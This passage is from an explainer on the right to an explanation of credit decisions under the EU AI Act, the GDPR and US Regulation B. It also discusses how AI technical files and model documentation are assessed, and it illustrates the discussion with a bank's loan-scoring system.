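The right covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure in point 2. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" make the last condition easy to meet. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, so the loan officer's involvement doesn't defeat the applicant's claim.

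EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only as far as other EU law doesn't already provide that right. The article sets no deadline for answering and no test of whether an explanation is clear.

It is also uncertain when the right begins. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026, but it was published before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), so on a literal reading the right already exists.

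Two provisions weaken that reading. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027, so until then a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system. The grace period for systems already in use covers deployers as well as providers, so a lender that kept an old design might avoid Article 86 for years. An applicant refused with the help of version 3.1 in 2027 would therefore have a weaker claim than one refused with the help of Scorer 3.2 in 2028, whose claim would be clear.

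### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

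Article 15 lets people obtain the data that an organisation holds on them. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are used.

The bank might say that its decisions are not solely automated, because a loan officer makes them. But under 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence over it.

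The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related defence in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA told the applicant their score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only informed them.

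The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it.

The Court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. The bank's case is not identical, because the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision, but it can use its logs to show how much its officers decide. If they overrule only 3 of 1,300 recommendations to refuse, the bank would struggle to argue that they make the decisions, and applicants could rely on the GDPR. The bank would have a better argument if they overruled 150 and gave reasons, and the applicant would then need Article 86.

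These GDPR rules may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments under which Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later member-state draft dropped that change. The wider proposal was still before the Council and Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), so a lender should check its progress before finalizing its letters.

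Joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together were also pending in June 2026, when IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) expected the Commission and the European Data Protection Board to release a draft soon, and perhaps a final version by the end of the year. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets Article 86 as applying only where the GDPR explanation does not. It asks that consumers not receive contradictory information depending on which law they invoke.

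### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy enough.

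Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from adding to what it had already told CK. It lost in October 2019. The agency had given CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how it had reached the score. The ruling was final, but the agency supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing it, decided the agency had done enough. CK went to court again.

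The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

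Another reason the Vienna court wanted checks was that there were clear signs the agency had explained a different calculation from the one that counted against CK. The information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the result of the actual profiling was that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information is "meaningful", and whether CK must be able to check that the information matches the real decision. It also asked what happens when it contains trade secrets or other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret.

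The judges began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the law's language versions. The Dutch word suggests usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and then considered the purpose of the right. People can't express their point of view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation".

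The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, because neither is concise and intelligible. A full list of the 1,800 tests in the bank's trees would therefore be useless to the person. The Court added that complexity doesn't relieve a controller of the duty to explain. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

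The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result of the actual profiling, and why that result differed from what it had told CK. A lender that sent out plausible, readable reasons from an unreliable explainer would fail this requirement.

The court didn't adopt the expert's list or decide exactly what CK should receive. It also treated the explanation as separate from the right to see one's own data, which comes from another part of Article 15, so an applicant should ask for both.

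### Trade secrets

Under the judgment, a controller must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or the court, rather than decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the applicant's right. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case. A court may let the applicant see all or part of the information if this goes no further than necessary, and she must receive at least some information. Austria's general exclusion was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The exclusion also covered third parties' secrets, so a bank can't simply cite its supplier's secrecy either.

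The conflict between secrecy and explanation is limited because the Court considers the formula, which a lender most wants to protect, a poor explanation anyway. The bank can give the applicant her own data, the main reasons and one counterfactual without revealing much about its 600 trees. Secrecy matters more when she doubts that the explanation is true, since checking it requires the model and perhaps other people's scores. The authority or court can examine these, but she then has to trust a check that she may not be allowed to see.

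### The American notice

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. It must normally respond within 30 days of a completed application, either with the reasons or with notice that the applicant can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

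The regulation's official commentary goes into more detail than anything in the AI Act. It says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, though it sets no fixed number. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. One accepted method is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The bank's reference group fits this method because applicants whose risk is just below the bank's cut-off narrowly pass.

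These rules specify what the notice must contain but don't set how well the applicant must understand it. The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of employment" is enough, even if she can't tell whether seven months was too short or what length would have been sufficient.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation and doesn't depend on the circular.

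| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Deployer | Controller, which may be a credit agency | Lender |
| Which decisions | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | Refusals of credit, with or without AI |
| What she receives | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The specific principal reasons |
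| Reconsideration | Not in the article | Human intervention and a right to contest, if the firm relies on a contract or consent | Not in the notice rules |

### Three explanations of one refusal

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, argues that a person's rights should determine what an explanation contains. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors affected the decision. The bank can likewise judge each draft explanation by asking what the applicant could do with it.

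The first draft gives her the formula: *Your risk of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S is the sum of the outputs of 600 decision trees. For you, S is −2.31, so the risk is 9%. We refuse loans above 5.7%.*

The second ranks the reasons: *The main reasons were a missed payment, your income and debts, and the short time you have spent in your present job.*

The third is a counterfactual: *If our records had shown no missed payment in the past year, and everything else had been the same, the estimated risk would have been 4.5% and the system would have recommended approval.*

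| Draft | Can she check the facts? | Can she correct an error? | Can she contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | No, it contains none of her facts | No | Hardly; she can repeat only the last calculation |
| Ranked reasons | Partly; she knows where to look but not what the bank recorded | Yes, if she finds one, but she can't tell whether it matters | Partly; she can argue against a reason |
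| Counterfactual | One fact only | Yes, and she knows that it would change the recommendation | Strongly if that fact is wrong, weakly if it is right |

The better draft depends on what went wrong. If the bank caused the missed payment by processing a transfer late, the counterfactual is best, because it identifies the mistake and shows that the mistake changed the decision. If the bank counted one of her debts twice, the counterfactual may distract her from the error, since it doesn't mention debts. The ranked reasons would help more, but she needs the recorded amount of debt to notice that it is too high.

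If every fact was right but she suspected that the model treats people of her origin worse, none of the drafts would help much. She would need to know how it treats other applicants, which an explanation of her own case doesn't include.

A semi-factual explanation could also save her wasted effort. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes these explanations, which identify facts that could have been different without changing the outcome. For example, the bank might tell her that staying in her job for two years would still have left her above the cut-off.

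A useful letter combines these elements: *Our scoring system estimated a 9% risk that you would default within twelve months, and it recommends refusal above 5.7%. A loan officer read your documents and followed the recommendation. The facts that counted most were a missed payment on 3 November 2027, your monthly income of €2,340 with debts of €11,800, and seven months in your present job. Without the missed payment, the system would have recommended approval. Two years in the job would not have been enough. We enclose all 40 facts that we used. If any is wrong, or you disagree with our decision, write to us and a different loan officer will decide again.*

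The bank must run the scorer to confirm both statements about what would have happened. These statements describe her application as it stood that day, so if the letter also advises her on a later application, it needs the conditions that Günther and colleagues put on their Explanation Cards. The bank can test the wording on past applicants, much as it tested its screen on loan officers.

### Explanation without a remedy

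The last sentence of the letter may matter more to the applicant than the rest, because without it she could prove that the bank caused the missed payment and still have no loan. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation but not to a new decision. Article 85, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets her complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't entitle her to a ruling on her loan.

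The bank's management accepts that officers may miss up to 90 decisive faults a year. Suppose that 60 of them lead to refusals and that a third of those applicants spot the fault from the letter. Those 20 people get a proper decision if the bank reconsiders, but otherwise they know exactly why they were wronged and are no better off. Even a court judgment may not bring a quick remedy. CK had a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

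The reply is that people need an explanation before they can use any remedy. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) says in its manual for businesses that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. BEUC cites another judgment of the Court of Justice, *Ligue des droits humains*, for the principle that people need the relevant facts to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. BEUC also expects that companies will avoid discriminatory criteria if they may have to disclose them. CK's experience supports the reply as well as the objection, because the mismatch between her score and the actual profiling came to light only after she insisted on an explanation.

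The objection seems right about Article 86 on its own. BEUC, which defends the right, partly shares the objection and warns that the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for a person to recognise a breach and complain.

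For consumer loans, another EU law provides much of what is missing. The 2023 directive on consumer credit covers most loans up to €100,000, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She has these rights even if a loan officer is involved, because the processing need not be solely automated. Article 86 doesn't apply to the extent that the directive already gives her an explanation. The directive doesn't cover a job applicant who was rejected with the help of a high-risk system, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not help either if a person made the final decision.

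The bank can check whether its remedy works by counting the reviews applicants request and the refusals it reverses. Suppose 120 refused applicants ask for a review in a year and the bank reverses 18 refusals, 15 of them because a recorded fact was wrong. It should correct those records, look for the same fault in other applications, and add the figures to the monitoring results in its technical file. If it reverses none, the bank may have made very few mistakes, or the second officer may be repeating the first one's decision. Adding a few old files with known faults to the review queue would show which is more likely.

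## Judging a finished file

The bank's own staff are the first to judge its technical file. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most Annex III systems, including credit scorers, do this check themselves through a procedure called internal control. No outside body takes part, so an official might not open the file until something goes wrong. The bank checks its quality management system and its file against the Act, signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the scorer in an EU database.

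Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body must assess the file and the quality management system. Most of the standards are unfinished, so nearly all of these providers would need a notified body today. AI in regulated products, such as lifts, goes through the product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

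The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other Annex III uses. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, except for systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the file. The bank's January retraining may qualify, but an inspector could object that a model that stays the same all year and is then replaced isn't continuing to learn. Repeating the assessment every January would be safer for the bank.

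### What an authority can see and do

Once the scorer is in use, a market surveillance authority can inspect it. For systems that banks provide or use in their financial services, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. A scorer that underestimates defaults can also endanger the bank itself, so supervisors of banks in the euro area's joint supervision system should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

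The authority has a right to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. It can see the source code only after a reasoned request, and only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article doesn't expressly mention the trained model, although the authority's general powers over products may well cover it. A provider that wants a quick inspection should offer a way to run the model.

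Officials must keep what they learn confidential, but Margoni and King (2026) point out that EU trade secrets law limits this protection by allowing some disclosures in the public interest. Under the EU's amending regulation, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. An equality body investigating the bank's treatment of young applicants could therefore read the accuracy figures for that group, but the applicants themselves have no right to obtain the documentation this way.

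According to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, a German data protection firm's copy of the article on penalties, breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and incorrect or misleading information can bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large firms, and the lower for small and medium-sized firms and, since the Act was amended, small mid-caps. For example, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for a deficient file, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

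### How good documentation is in practice

The high-risk duties have not begun and the finished files will be confidential, so most of the evidence about quality comes from older, voluntary documents. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets, modelled on the sheets that electronics makers supply with components. Soon afterwards, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents describing what a trained model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it should not be used. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers a model card template, and researchers have studied thousands of cards.

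Many model cards are nearly empty. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 378 cards and found that, on average, 17% of sections had content that matched their title. Another 9% had a heading with nothing under it, and 2% had content that didn't fit the heading. Most of the rest were missing. More than half the cards had sections on the model's details, training data and intended use, but cards tended to omit ethical considerations and caveats.

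*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that authors filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The most downloaded models had longer cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% of 100 cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability. The studies differ on evaluation, perhaps because a set of 100 cards contains fewer neglected models. In both, authors described how they built a model more often than where it fails or how to interpret it.

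A newer measure uses the "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated 97,940 of these lists from Hugging Face pages and scored their completeness, which averaged 54 out of 100. Scores for the model card section correlated strongly with total scores (0.89), partly because the section counts towards the total.

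All these studies measure whether information is present. Some do so carefully. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people each checked 39 items for 500 models, and marked an item as only partly available if they had to look for it in a linked paper. But none of these scores depends on repeating the developer's tests, so a card that reported an AUROC inflated by data leakage could still get full marks.

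### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A bank that rents a language model also depends on what the model company discloses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 model companies on 100 indicators, each about information that a company could publish. The average score was 37 in the first index, in October 2023 (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024), 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

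The 18-point drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's team replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added companies it had never scored before. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports and the team wrote the other six. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to prepare a report.

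Outsiders can compile these scores only from public information. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". The AI Act's technical file is one such disclosure, so researchers won't be able to study it as they have studied model cards unless authorities publish results.

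Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out systems under an authority's supervision, could provide some evaluations of finished files. AESIA developed its guide to the technical file with participants in Spain's pilot sandbox. The guide uses two example systems, one for promoting employees and one for granting public aid. It consists of instructions and a self-assessment questionnaire, though, with no evaluation of files that firms produced. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for credit scorers begin.

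### One file, written two ways

Here are two versions of the same extract from the bank's file, with illustrative figures.

| | Sounds complete | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *We rigorously validated Scorer 3.2 on a large, representative data set, and it achieved 89% accuracy.* | *The scorer flagged 350 of 500 defaulters (70%; 95% interval 66–74%) and 950 of 9,500 repayers. On 1 October 2026, before the test, we had set a minimum of 65% for the lower end of the interval. Applicants under 25 did not meet it (28 of 40, or 70%; 56–84%).* |
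| Repeatability | *Our mature development process makes all results fully reproducible.* | *We trained the model five times from the archived code, data and seed, and all five gave identical scores. The test report contains the model file's fingerprint.* |
| Explanation | *Industry-standard SHAP explanations give loan officers full insight into every score.* | *The explanations passed six of eight tests. Only 71% of contributions were close to the effect of changing that input alone. Officers who saw the explanations caught 68% of planted faults, against 52% for those who did not.* |

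The 89% in the left column is correct, but a rule that predicts everyone will repay gets 95%. A completeness score would rate the columns equally, since both say something about all three subjects. A hurried assessor might even prefer the left one, because it admits no failures. The figures on the right could still be wrong or invented, but an assessor can find out:

| Claim | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it |
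|---|---|---|
| Recall is 70% | Do the raw results give the same counts? | The score and outcome of every test applicant, with the signed log |
| The bank set the minimum before the test | Who can confirm the date? | A copy that somebody outside the modelling team received before the test |
| The test used only what the bank knew when it decided | Could any input have revealed the outcome? | The date on which the bank recorded each input, and the preparation code if necessary |
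| Retraining gives identical scores | Is the archived model the one that scored real applicants? | Matching fingerprints, and logged applications scored again in front of the assessor |
| The explanations name the right inputs | What happens to the score when those inputs change? | Real refusals, rerun with other values |
| Officers catch more faults with the explanation | Do they also catch them in ordinary work? | Results for each officer, including faulty files added to the normal queue |

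The assessor should choose which logged applications to rerun, because if the bank chooses them, she learns almost nothing about the rest. If she picks 300 at random and every score matches, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all logged scores would differ on a second run.

Leakage is harder to check because the evidence may be in code that she can't yet see. She can start by comparing predicted with actual defaults among customers the bank has approved since launch. If the model predicted 200 defaults and 320 occurred, the cause could as easily be a recession as leakage, but the gap would help her justify asking for the code.

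*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks and tries it on a car system. The paper distinguishes controls, which establish that a procedure or safeguard exists, from tests, which measure what the system does. Its check on accuracy and uncertainty is a test of calibration, but all seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over. An assessor who used only those seven could pass a bank whose officers never catch a fault, so she should also ask for results like the bank's 68%.

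She also needs grounds for rejecting a poorly chosen metric. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* recommends that standards require metrics and thresholds to be "demonstrably appropriate". Until such a standard exists, she can tell the bank that its 89% is uninformative, but she has no agreed rule to cite.

### Ritual or record

The main criticism of this paperwork is that firms could learn to write files that please an assessor without improving their systems. The work would also burden small firms most, because a file takes much the same effort whether the scorer has one customer or a hundred. If a file takes 150 working days (an illustrative figure), that is about an eighth of a year's work for a start-up of six people, but a tiny share of a large bank's.

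The complaint about cost has official support, but the cost has hardly been measured. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it forecast that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In its amending regulation, the EU acknowledges that the burden has been heavier than expected but gives no amount. The simplified form for smaller firms may reduce the writing, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it leaves many of the substantive requirements in place.

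Software can also do some of the writing. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model wrote model cards from developers' files, and it left considerably more sections empty when it wasn't given the accompanying paper. A start-up could use a language model to arrange its test results, but somebody would still have to run the tests.

The history of the Epic sepsis model supports the claim that documentation reveals few of a model's problems. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers tested it on other patients and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

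Defenders of documentation can reply that a dated, signed record is useful even if nobody reads it at first. Suppose that in 2030 an authority finds that the bank has wrongly refused many applicants under 25. The file shows that the bank knew in 2026 how weak its evidence for this group was, and that it promised a new test and a second review of every refusal. The authority can ask for proof that the bank did both. Without the entry, the bank could say that nobody had foreseen the problem. The Austrian credit case gives this reply some support, though it is only one case and took years. Because the agency had described CK's good credit standing in writing, the court could see that this description didn't match the actual assessment.

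The reply also has a weakness, because a precise file gives an authority more to use against its author than a vague one does. A cautious lawyer might well advise the bank to submit the vague version in the left column. Authorities can counter this by treating claims that nobody can check as a breach of the duty to provide information in "a clear and comprehensive form", and by being more lenient when a provider disclosed a fault and acted on it.

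So far, the evidence on both sides consists mostly of single cases and comparisons with voluntary documents. A trial could provide better evidence before December 2027. Authorities could take files from their sandboxes, plant known faults in the files and the systems, and give each file to several assessors working separately. They would record how many faults each assessor caught, how often the assessors agreed, and how many hours the firms and assessors spent. If the providers' own staff assessed the same files and caught far fewer faults, the Commission would have a reason to end self-assessment for uses such as credit scoring.
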